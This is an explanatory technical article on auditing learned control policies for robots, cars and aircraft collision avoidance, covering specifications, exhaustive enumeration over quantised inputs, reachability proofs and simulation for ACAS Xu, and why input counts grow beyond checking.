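# Auditing learned control policies in robots and autonomous vehicles

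## Learned controllers and what an audit of one has to show

A learned control policy is a function that maps a machine's sensor readings to its next action. Its parameters come from data or from trial and error rather than from a formula an engineer wrote. Most are neural networks. Learned policies fly drones, steer cars, balance legged robots and move robot arms. Auditing a policy means establishing what it will do across the conditions it will meet. This is harder than it was for older control software. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the same growth in complexity that made the new policies useful.

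### The policy, the plant and the closed loop

Researchers often use adaptive cruise control as a convenient example. One car follows another along a single lane. In the version in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), the front car keeps a constant speed, and the controller takes the gap between the cars and their relative speed and returns an acceleration. Here, "policy" and "controller" both mean the function from those two inputs to the acceleration.

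The plant is the physical system that the policy controls, described by equations of motion. For the two cars, the relative speed determines how fast the gap changes, and the acceleration determines how fast the relative speed changes. The policy and the plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the policy's next input. If x(t) is the situation at step t and u(t) is the action, then the policy is u(t) = π(x(t)) and the plant is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Questions about safety mostly concern the whole sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), ..., which depends on both π and f.

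The state is the set of physical quantities that determine what happens next, such as the gap between vehicles and their speeds. The observation is what the sensors deliver. The two are nearly the same with a good radar, but a camera gives the controller an image in which the gap is only implicit.

An audit also has to identify where the controller ends. In the highway-driving system of *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the network produces three numbers, and the surrounding software uses them to compute the car's acceleration. An audit of the network alone would cover only part of the function that drives the car.

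### How engineers obtain a policy, and why the weights are hard to read

Imitation learning trains a network to match the recorded actions of an expert performing the task, such as a human driver or an older controller. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary curve-fitting on pairs of states and actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a high reward does not guarantee any other property. A third method trains a network to reproduce a large table of actions that engineers have computed by optimisation, using far less memory than the table. The neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was made this way.

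How a learned policy was produced affects what an auditor can compare it with. If it was compressed from a table, the auditor can check it against every entry in the original. If it was trained by imitation, the auditor has correct answers only for the situations the expert encountered. After reinforcement learning, the auditor may have only the reward to compare it with.

A reviewer can inspect a conventional cruise controller by reading its code. The controller in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) takes as input the distance to the car ahead, its own car's speed and the driver's set speed. It switches between holding the set speed and holding a safe distance. In each mode, it computes acceleration from the current error in that speed or distance, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A reviewer can find the line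 that handles a short gap and check whether its constants are right.

The cruise-control network in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) has five hidden layers of 20 units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. There are 1,600 weights between the hidden layers alone, and no particular group of them contains the rule for short gaps. Changing one weight can shift the acceleration over a wide range of gaps and speeds. Anyone with the network file can repeat the arithmetic exactly. But in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) judged traditional verification tools inapplicable to neural networks because the networks are large, nonlinear and often incomprehensible to people.

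### Four kinds of policy

What a policy takes in largely decides how far an audit can get.

The simplest kind of controller is a lookup table, which divides the possible inputs into a finite number of cells and stores one action for each. Tables can be learned as well as written by hand. Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that learn by the same gradient methods as neural networks and translate exactly into a digital circuit with finitely many input cells.

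The next kind of controller is a small network that takes a few state variables, such as a cruise controller that takes the gap and speeds. The inputs are real numbers, so they have infinitely many possible values, but each input has a physical meaning and a known range. ACAS Xu is another example. The version used as a test problem in the yearly competition for network-verification tools has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

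A network that reads camera or lidar data takes in thousands or millions of numbers. The largest input in the same competition, from an aerospace benchmark, has 1.2 million. Such inputs are also hard to model, because the same gap to the car ahead produces countless different images as the light, the road surface and the car itself vary, and there is no equation of motion for pixels. Tran and Xiang consider it unreasonable to expect a formal model of the surroundings in which such a system works. At best there are recordings, realistic simulators and networks that generate images.

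Among learned controllers, vision-language-action models take in the most information. They are large networks that receive camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and output movements. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 as leading examples, all trained by imitation. The output is typically a short sequence of actions called a chunk, which recent models produce by repeatedly refining a first guess, as *MANGO* (2026) describes. The robot carries out the first few actions of the chunk, then plans again from new images (*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) gives the formal description). Until it plans again, new camera images don't affect what it does. Because the instruction is part of the input, every sentence that someone might type is another case for an audit to consider.

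Policies of all these kinds can have a memory. A recurrent network, for instance, carries internal values from one step to the next, so its action depends on its whole input history. If it receives two numbers per step, that history contains 200 numbers after a hundred steps. An auditor can instead treat the internal values as additional state variables, which makes the policy memoryless but the state larger.

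Other policies return a probability distribution over actions for each input, and the machine samples its action from that distribution. The same input can then lead to a good action on one run and a bad one on the next, so a passed test doesn't show that the policy will always act well on that input. The requirement to be checked also needs to be chosen carefully. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) suggests, for robots with a finite set of actions, checking that the most probable action is never a forbidden one. That is enough if the robot always takes the most probable action, but a robot that samples may still pick a forbidden one.

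### The three parts of an audit claim

The claim that a controller is safe is too vague to check unless it includes a specification, the conditions under which the controller meets it, and the strength of the guarantee.

The specification states precisely what the system must always do, never do or eventually reach. The cruise controller in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, for example, must always keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed in metres per second, which comes to 52 metres at 30 metres per second. Temporal logics express such requirements with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". One of them, Signal Temporal Logic, adds time limits and a score for how narrowly a run met or missed the requirement. Requirements are often easier to write for a whole vehicle than for its components. It is far less clear, for instance, what "never collide" requires of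 the component that picks out pedestrians in an image.

The conditions are the situations for which the claim holds. In the same cruise-control problem, the front car starts between 79 and 100 metres ahead, both cars start within a very narrow band of speeds, the front car brakes steadily, nothing disturbs either car, and the run ends after 50 steps of a tenth of a second. Manufacturers instead describe conditions through an operational design domain, which declares the roads, weather, speeds and tasks a system is meant for. RoboticLab's *Validation Approaches*, a teaching text, lists weather, lighting, clutter and interference among the conditions sensors depend on, and warns that engineers can hardly reproduce or bound them in full. Because a description such as "dry motorways in daylight" is not a set of numerical ranges, somebody has to argue that the ranges used in the analysis cover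 the declared domain. A proof about the controller does not establish this.

From strongest to weakest, an audit can claim that a controller meets a requirement in every case, that it does so with a stated probability, or only that a search found no failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and their co-authors draw related distinctions among simulation methods, which can look for any failure (falsification), look for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. One failure is enough to show that the controller does not always meet the requirement, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that it does.

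Three published exercises show how differently the parts can combine:

| Exercise | Specification | Conditions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control in *Polyhedral Enclosures* | Gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 times own speed | Narrow band of starting states, steadily braking front car, 5 seconds | Every case, if the proof succeeds |
| Cruise control by Kresse and colleagues, after repair | No rear-end collision | Front car at constant speed; about 96% of the approach states, within a maximum gap, from which braking still helps; no time limit | Every case |
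| A simulated car by Kresse and colleagues, before repair | No entry into an unsafe state | 1,000 sampled runs | No failure found |

The verdict on the same controller can change with the strength of the claim being checked. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship through random winds, and it performed very well on average. Their analysis of every case then proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range, because of unlikely gusts that the trials had not revealed.

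### One decision and the whole loop

A specification can concern a single decision or the closed loop. A single-decision property involves only the network and relates one input to one output, as in "if the gap is below 30 metres, brake fully". Closed-loop properties relate the starting state to everything that happens afterwards.

Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 20 metres per second, and full braking reduces the closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. Removing a closing speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 metres here. The car's policy holds speed until the gap falls below 30 metres and then brakes fully, so the cars collide at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. The error is holding speed at a gap of 40 metres, before the braking rule applies. Each decision still looks sensible on its own, because at 35 metres the road ahead is clear and there is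 no emergency, and at 29 metres the car is already braking as hard as it can.

Kresse and colleagues use the term "losing set" for the states from which a crash is unavoidable. Forbidding the last action before impact is therefore useless, because the decision that made the crash unavoidable may have come many steps earlier.

Checks of single decisions can still support a claim about the loop when combined with an argument about the plant. In the example, the better rule is to brake fully before the gap shrinks to v²/10, with a margin for the distance covered between two decisions. From any state on the safe side of that line, every action the rule allows leads to another state on the safe side, so this set of states is an invariant. Teuber and colleagues take an invariant already proved for the plant, derive from it what each decision must satisfy, and check the network against that requirement,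 which yields a guarantee without a time limit. They write that checks of the network that ignore the physics cannot justify the safety of the whole system.

A small average error on recorded demonstrations does not guarantee good behaviour in closed loop, so an auditor who receives only that figure has learned little about how the controller will behave in operation. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied conditions that look harmless, with a smooth expert and a plant in which disturbances die away by themselves. They proved that, for some tasks of this sort, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has a closed-loop error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The demonstrations are compatible with two different plants,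 and a policy that imitates the expert well enough for both makes one of them unstable. Executing actions in chunks can avoid the effect, as can some randomised policies or demonstrations that spread widely around the expert's usual path. In their simulations, plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, a policy that refines random noise into an action drifted less, and chunking reduced the drift further.

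### Sound and complete methods

A verification method that tries to cover every case can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. A sound method never declares an unsafe system safe, and a complete method always reaches an answer. Soundness matters more in an audit, and the scoring of the verification competition reflects this. A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150 points. The competition reported by Ladner and colleagues included entrants that can fail in each way. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, computes bounds on the network's outputs and returns "unknown" if they are too loose to prove the property. SobolBox searches sampled inputs for violations and may report that a property holds if it finds none, an approach its developer describes as unsound.

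Completeness is often attainable when verifying a network on its own. The usual method, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop*, is to split a problem with loose bounds into smaller ones until each has a proof or one yields a counterexample, but the number of pieces can grow too large for any time limit. For the closed loop, completeness is also limited in principle, because no algorithm can compute exactly which states are reachable for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. Sound methods therefore generally compute a set that contains all the reachable states and possibly some others.

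A failed proof therefore does not show that a controller is unsafe. Kresse and colleagues could not certify the simulated car in the table, although it had completed 1,000 runs without a violation. Their analysis flagged a possible violation after three time steps, which may have been a rare event that the runs missed or a product of the loose bounds. After they changed the action in 39 cells of the controller, the proof succeeded.

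For a complex machine, no kind of evidence can show that a controller meets a demanding specification in every case across a wide range of conditions. Enumeration and proof can cover every case, but usually only for narrower conditions or for a specification about single decisions. Searches in simulation can test a demanding specification across a wide range of conditions, but finding no failures proves nothing about the cases they did not try. Trials and operating records can support a claim about probability, though only for conditions like those the machine met. Developers who need approval commonly combine several such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

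## Checking every case: lookup tables, quantised inputs and the growth of the count

The most direct way to audit a policy is to run it on every possible input and check each output. This method, called exhaustive enumeration, requires a finite set of inputs that is small enough to check in full. Its best-documented success is with ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### From a table to 45 networks

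In an ACAS Xu encounter, the aircraft carrying the system is the ownship and the other aircraft is the intruder. The turn logic takes seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

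Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* how engineers computed this policy by dynamic programming. The engineers first restricted each quantity to a finite set of values. They then set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards in time. For each state and each advisory, it averages the penalties of the states that could follow, allowing for random manoeuvres by the intruder and a slow response from the pilot. The result is a table with a score for every advisory in every state on the grid. In flight, the system interpolates between neighbouring entries and picks the advisory with the best score.

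Checking every case works only with few variables. The designers therefore compressed everything about the vertical situation into one number, τ, before computing the turn logic. Even so, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full computation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the horizontal table by a factor of about 180 still leaves around two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

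Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a version that needs only 2.4 megabytes. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five quantities and returns five scores. The ACAS X standard still uses tables. The neural version is a research prototype, but it became the standard test problem for verification tools because it is small, realistic and safety-critical.

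### Running the network on every grid point

Most of those tools analyse the arithmetic inside the network, which is slow in the worst case because the general problem is NP-complete (the next section explains why). Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoided this analysis by placing a rounding step in front of the network, so that it only receives points on the table's grid. The policy becomes π(q(x)), where q(x) is the grid point nearest to x, and the network has only as many possible inputs as the grid has points.

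To check a requirement of the form "for every input that satisfies P, the output satisfies R", the auditor lists every grid point that an input satisfying P can round to, runs the network on each, and checks that the output satisfies R. The list has to include points just outside the range in P if inputs inside the range round to them.

Jia and Rinard could not get the original table, which its owners withheld for regulatory reasons. They modified an open-source relative, HorizontalCAS, to produce a similar one, and trained two networks for a single combination of τ (5 seconds) and previous advisory (weak right). The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed:

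32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 cases.

On one processor core, the smaller network took 0.38 seconds to run on every case and the larger one took 0.87 seconds. An auditor who stores the outputs can then check any further requirement on single decisions by searching them. Counting the violations is also easy, whereas for networks without rounding it is a research problem, which *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) studies.

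Many verifiers are slow on one property, which requires the network to switch from weak right to strong left when an intruder is near and in a certain position. Only 60 grid points meet its conditions, and checking them took 0.002 seconds for either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal arithmetic, needed 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger. The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, because ReluVal covers every real-valued input in the range and enumeration covers only the 60 points. But the times also show that the speed of enumeration hardly depends on how complicated the network is. Enumeration works for any architecture that always gives the same output for the same input.

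Enumeration can also account for rounding errors, which matters in certification. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so the network on the aircraft does not compute exactly what its equations prescribe. Many verifiers do not account for this difference and can return a wrong result because of it. An auditor who enumerates can avoid this problem by running the actual flight program on the flight hardware.

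Enumeration requires the aircraft to fly with the rounding step in place. The step adds a negligible amount to the running time, about 2%. The loss of detail matters more, since the grid in this experiment has speeds 50 feet per second apart. To justify the rounding, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which advice from the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. The networks also do not reproduce the table perfectly. The larger one gives a different advisory at about 1.5% of grid points, or some 12,600 entries. Enumeration finds all of these differences, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

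### Searching backwards from the collisions

Everything above concerns single decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the closed loop never ends in a collision, using the original 45 networks and their full range of training speeds.

Their assumptions are much more favourable than the conditions the real system would face, so a failure under them is serious. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship has perfect sensors and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. It counts as a collision, strictly a near mid-air collision, if they come less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

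Bak and Tran rounded the state, meaning the relative position, the heading and the two speeds, before passing it to the networks. Only the controller's view of the situation is coarse, and the aircraft themselves still move continuously. They then worked backwards from the collisions, which occupy a far smaller region than the possible starting states. Because only relative positions matter, they could fix the intruder at the origin, flying east. They divided the collision states as follows:

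- 4 cells for the position of the ownship, each 500 feet wide
- 11 ranges for its speed and 12 for the intruder's, each 100 feet per second wide
- 240 ranges for its heading, each 1.5 degrees wide
- 5 previous advisories
- 2 vertical situations, with the aircraft either at the same altitude or approaching the same altitude

Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 partitions. For each one, the algorithm computes the set of states from which the aircraft could have arrived one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the motion is a linear map that the algorithm can invert exactly. It then lists the rounded states that this earlier set touches and runs the networks on each. The algorithm keeps the parts of the set where a network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, discards the rest, and goes back another second. The partition is safe if nothing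 remains, and unsafe if the backward steps reach a legitimate starting state.

The search usually found an unsafe trajectory in less than a minute. Bak and Tran reran the original networks from the same starting states without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, a fast intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn at once, but the slow ownship still cannot get out of the way. A longer detection range might fix that. In a more disturbing encounter, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path when the system orders a turn that brings it back. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. At that moment the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are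 the same direction in space but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

They then got a proof to succeed by restricting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and making the grid twice as fine in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and further refinement produced a real collision at 964 feet per second. The proof therefore covers only a narrow band at the top of the speed range the system was designed for.

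Even inside that band, the proof has two limits. It covers the controller with rounding, and Bak and Tran warn that the original controller may still be unsafe. It also checks for collisions only once a second, although two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Known techniques can cover the time between checks by slightly enlarging the sets, but this loses some precision.

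If the user keeps halving the rounding steps, the method is guaranteed eventually either to prove a rounded version safe or to find a collision in the original. This may take a long time, because in the worst case the halving continues until the grid is as fine as the computer's number precision allows.

### Random simulation of the same aircraft

Bak and Tran also ran ordinary simulations of the same system under the same ideal assumptions. They chose starting states uniformly at random from the whole operating range. Each batch had 1.5 million runs, the number engineers had used in the original evaluation of the networks, and they repeated each batch a hundred times.

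With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million runs produced 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. With the aircraft approaching the same altitude, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. An auditor who ran a single batch in this second case would most likely have seen no collisions, although the backward search found a failure in under a minute.

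The simulations found only collisions between a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, no ownship in a simulated collision flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. When they were approaching the same altitude, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964. Someone reading only the simulation results might reasonably have concluded that an ownship flying at 600 feet per second was safe.

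These figures are not accident rates, because speeds in real traffic are not uniformly distributed. The original evaluation therefore drew its encounters from a statistical model of actual flights. Simulation of that kind estimates how often collisions happen, which enumeration does not. But a low average collision rate does not rule out encounters like the one with the intruder from behind, in which the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have occurred.

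### Later work on tables and rounded controllers

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, made enumeration part of the design as well as a test. They trained networks on the tables of two open-source systems related to ACAS X, then ran the networks on every table entry. The 40 networks for turns covered 53,792 entries each and matched the table's advisory for 99.65% of them on average. The nine for climbs and descents covered 4,053,465 entries each and matched 97.77% on average. The team stored the correct advisory for every remaining entry in a small lookup table, which the system checks before it uses the network. The combined system, called a safety net, therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point by construction. A less accurate network only makes the correction table larger. For climbs and descents, corrections already take up 99.4% of the memory.

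This guarantee, too, applies only to the grid points. In operation, the system replaces each measured state with the nearest grid point, whereas the original design interpolates. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that also covered the states between grid points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to prove that every advisory the network could give within each box was consistent with the table. To make that feasible, they fixed both speeds and set τ to zero.

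Even a network that agrees with the table is not necessarily safe. The table contains the best advice under a particular model of how aircraft and pilots behave, with penalties that set the trade-off between collisions and unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues show states in which no manoeuvre can prevent a collision and the best policy is to give no advice. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table, so it remains unclear how many of the collisions they found result from the compression and how many would also occur under the original policy.

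Other researchers build the rounding in from the start. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) places a rounding layer between the input and the first hidden layer throughout training, so the network learns to act well with the coarse information it will have. Kresse and colleagues use controllers of this type. Their analysis runs forwards from the starting states and visits only the cells that the machine can reach. In a simulated spacecraft-docking task, they repaired one controller by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total, which implies more than 300 million cells. The analysis can merge sets of states that land in the same cell, which keeps the number of sets from multiplying at every step but makes the result less precise. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important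 remaining challenge.

Networks can also be verified without rounding. Teuber and colleagues' method starts from an invariant already proved for the plant, and they applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance. The method either verifies a network for unlimited time or lists all the regions in which the network fails.

### How the count grows

ACAS Xu suits enumeration because each network has only five inputs. If a policy has n inputs and each can take k values, the number of cases is

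k × k × ... × k = kⁿ.

Jia and Rinard's larger network ran at almost exactly a million cases per second. At that speed, checking a policy with 12 inputs and 10 values for each takes 10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. With 100 values for each input, there are 10²⁴ cases, and checking them takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ years, more than twice the age of the universe. A policy for a robot arm with six joints has 12 inputs even if it receives only the angle and speed of each joint.

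The count grows the same way in collision avoidance with more than one intruder. On Jia and Rinard's grid, each additional intruder adds its own distance, direction, heading and speed, which multiplies the count by 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 = 215,168. Checking a single network would take about two days with two intruders and more than a thousand years with three. ACAS X keeps its tables small by scoring each intruder separately and choosing the advisory whose worst score is best. But checking every entry for one intruder then provides little evidence about the advice the system gives when there are several.

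Checking every possible input is infeasible when the inputs are images. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, far smaller than the output of any vehicle's camera, consists of 30,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰ such images, or about 10⁷²²⁴⁷.

| Input to the policy | Number of cases | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| One network, grid of Jia and Rinard | 860,672 | 0.9 seconds |
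| One partition of the full ACAS Xu range, estimate by Christensen and colleagues | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 20 minutes |
| Two intruders at once | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 2 days |
| 12 inputs, 10 values each | 10¹² | 12 days |
| Three intruders at once | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1,300 years |
| 12 inputs, 100 values each | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰ years |
| Colour image, 100 × 100 pixels | about 10^72,247 | about 10^72,234 years |

Faster computers help very little. In the same time, a machine 100 times as fast can handle only two more inputs with ten values each, or one more with 100 values. A thousand processors would finish the three-intruder case in a little over a year, but even a million would need about 30,000 years for 12 inputs with 100 values each, and no number of computers would be enough for the image.

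The count also rises if the audit covers more than one decision. Bak and Tran's intruder flies straight. If it could choose among three turns every second, a minute of flight could follow 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, different paths from each starting state. Merging the paths that arrive in the same cell avoids most of that growth, but it doesn't stop the number of cells from growing.

### When a grid covers the points between

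With a rounding step in place, the policy never receives the points between grid points. Without one, a clean run over the grid proves nothing about them unless the auditor also knows how quickly the output can change. The usual form of that knowledge is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Here ‖x − y‖ is the largest difference between the two in any single input.

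Suppose a cruise controller must brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder whenever the gap is between 10 and 30 metres, and its braking changes by at most 2 metres per second squared for each metre of gap. If an auditor tests gaps half a metre apart, every gap in the range is within a quarter of a metre of a tested one, so the braking there can be at most 0.5 metres per second squared weaker than in the nearest test. If the braking is at least 5.5 in every test, the requirement holds for the whole range, including the infinitely many gaps the auditor did not test.

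In general, suppose that every tested output meets the requirement with a margin m to spare. The tests cover everything if no input is further than m/L from a tested one, which allows a spacing of 2m/L. With n inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the grid needs about

(L / 2m)ⁿ

points. The Lipschitz constant has made the number finite, but n is still in the exponent. With L = 10 and m = 0.1, there are 50 values per input. A policy with five inputs takes about five minutes at a million cases per second, and one with 12 inputs takes nearly 8 million years.

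Choosing the test points more cleverly cannot avoid this. Each test covers a cube of side 2m/L around it, with a volume of (2m/L)ⁿ, so filling the whole space takes at least (L/2m)ⁿ tests. If the auditor uses fewer, some input lies further than m/L from every test. A policy could have a margin of exactly m at every tested point and dip just below the requirement at that input, without its margin changing faster than the rate L. The auditor would get the same results from this policy as from a safe one.

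In practice, L is also hard to obtain. Multiplying together the greatest amplification in each layer of the network gives a valid upper bound, but often one far above the true value, and a bound ten times too high multiplies the number of grid points by 10ⁿ. Estimating L from the test results gives no guarantee, because the function may be steepest between the tested points.

Some policies also have no Lipschitz constant. An advisory such as "strong left" either applies or does not, so the output jumps wherever the policy switches advisories. The auditor can work with the underlying scores and require the winning advisory to lead by some margin, but at the switching points the lead is zero and no grid is fine enough. Even when a network is smooth in its inputs, the inputs can jump as the aircraft moves, as in the collision that Bak and Tran traced to the jump from −180 to +180 degrees.

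Designers can also choose the cells to suit the task. *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (2026) describes a controller that learns to divide the state space into a set number of regions, stores one fixed sequence of controls for each, and is verified region by region. If the task is simple enough, the number of regions need not grow as kⁿ. The verifier must still show that the stored controls work for every state in a region, which requires knowing the plant as well as the controller.

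### What black-box queries cannot exclude

An outside auditor often has no access to the weights and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Suppose the auditor has tried N inputs and every output was acceptable. Some other policy gives the same outputs on those N inputs but a dangerous output on an input the auditor did not try, and the results cannot rule that policy out. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs does not help, because both policies give the same outputs and so lead the auditor to choose the same inputs.

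An auditor who has checked only some of a policy's possible inputs has to add an assumption to say anything about the rest. A digital computer has only finitely many inputs, but there can be too many to check. A single ACAS Xu network takes five 32-bit numbers, which have 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. The assumption can be a Lipschitz constant, a rounding step known to be in place, or random sampling from the conditions the machine will meet. Random sampling supports only a claim about probability.

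Policies with memory are even harder to check, because a dangerous output may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves a limit for controllers that operate on an unbounded grid. No algorithm, even one given full descriptions of two such controllers, can always calculate a finite test length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every input. Physical controllers have finite memory, so a sufficient length does exist for them, but it can be roughly as large as the number of internal states. A recurrent network that carries 64 numbers of 32 bits has about 10⁶¹⁶ states.

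### Images that never occur, and coarser rounding

Nearly all the images in this count are meaningless noise that no camera on a road will ever record. To leave them out of an audit and check only the images that can occur, an auditor would need a list or an exact description of those images, and nobody has one. Recorded images omit most of the combinations of weather, light, dirt and damage that the camera will eventually be exposed to.

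A simulator that draws images from a few settings gives a definite set of images to check. With 12 settings, such as the position of the sun, the wetness of the road and the colour of the car ahead, and 10 values for each, there are 10¹² images. Checking them all might be manageable if the simulator were fast enough, but the result would apply only to images that the simulator can draw. The section on camera images considers how far such simulators can support a proof.

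Coarser rounding directly reduces the count. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) tested how coarse the rounding can be on five simulated robots. The policies needed 3 to 8 bits per input (8 to 256 values), depending on the robot, to perform as well as ordinary networks. When performance fell, rounding the inputs was generally a bigger cause than rounding inside the network. Kresse and Lampert attribute this to the loss of small differences between sensor readings that fine control depends on.

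The number of cases to check varies enormously between robots. Two of the robots, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah", both have 17 inputs. The walker needs 3 bits for each input, giving 8¹⁷ or about 2 × 10¹⁵ cases. Checking them all at a million per second would take 71 years, but a thousand processors working at that rate would finish in less than a month. An auditor could therefore check the walker's decision in every case. The half-cheetah needs 8 bits per input, giving about 10⁴¹ cases. A simulated humanoid has 376 inputs and needs 4 bits for each, giving about 10⁴⁵³ cases.

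Better architectures still leave too many input combinations to check. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025), Kresse and Lampert trained circuit-based controllers of the type that Kresse and colleagues later repaired, using 63 thresholds to round each input to one of 64 values. The controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks on four of the same five robots. On the half-cheetah, their median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks, and recovering most of the difference took a much larger circuit with finer rounding. The circuits can produce 100 million actions per second, and an auditor can read off which inputs they use. The humanoid controllers used 275 of the 376 inputs on average, but 275 inputs with 64 values each still have about 10⁴⁹⁷ combinations.

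Even extreme rounding leaves too many images to check. If each of the 30,000 numbers in the small colour image could only be 0 or 1, there would still be about 10⁹⁰³¹ possible images. Reducing the picture to 10 by 10 pixels in pure black and white leaves 2¹⁰⁰ images, which would still take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check, and hardly anyone could drive using a picture that coarse.

Coarse rounding also forces a safe closed-loop controller to be more cautious, because it must choose one action for every state in a cell. In the earlier example, a car closes on another at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to brake. If a single cell covers all gaps from 30 to 50 metres, a safe controller must start braking by the time the gap shrinks to 50 metres. With finer information, it could wait until 40 metres. When many variables are rounded coarsely, this caution can make a machine too slow or hesitant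 to be useful.

An auditor must make sure that the product includes the rounding step. Verifying the rounded version is not enough if the developer ships the original. The two may behave almost identically, but they can choose different actions near the edge of a cell, and in closed loop a small difference at one step can change the states and actions that follow. If the rounding step does ship, the verified and deployed functions are the same. Even then, a sensor error of a few metres can put the measured state in a neighbouring cell, whose action may be wrong for the machine's true position. A proof like Bak and Tran's, which assumes perfect sensors, would have to check the neighbouring cells too to allow for such errors.

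## Proving properties of a single decision

A network verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once, whereas enumeration requires a finite list. The user supplies a trained network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. The set is usually a box, which gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit. The verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, but it applies only to a single decision and not to what the machine does next.

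### Bounding a network with two units

Most of the networks in this field use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Here y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. If the requirement is y ≤ 1.5, a verifier has to derive from the units that y meets it.

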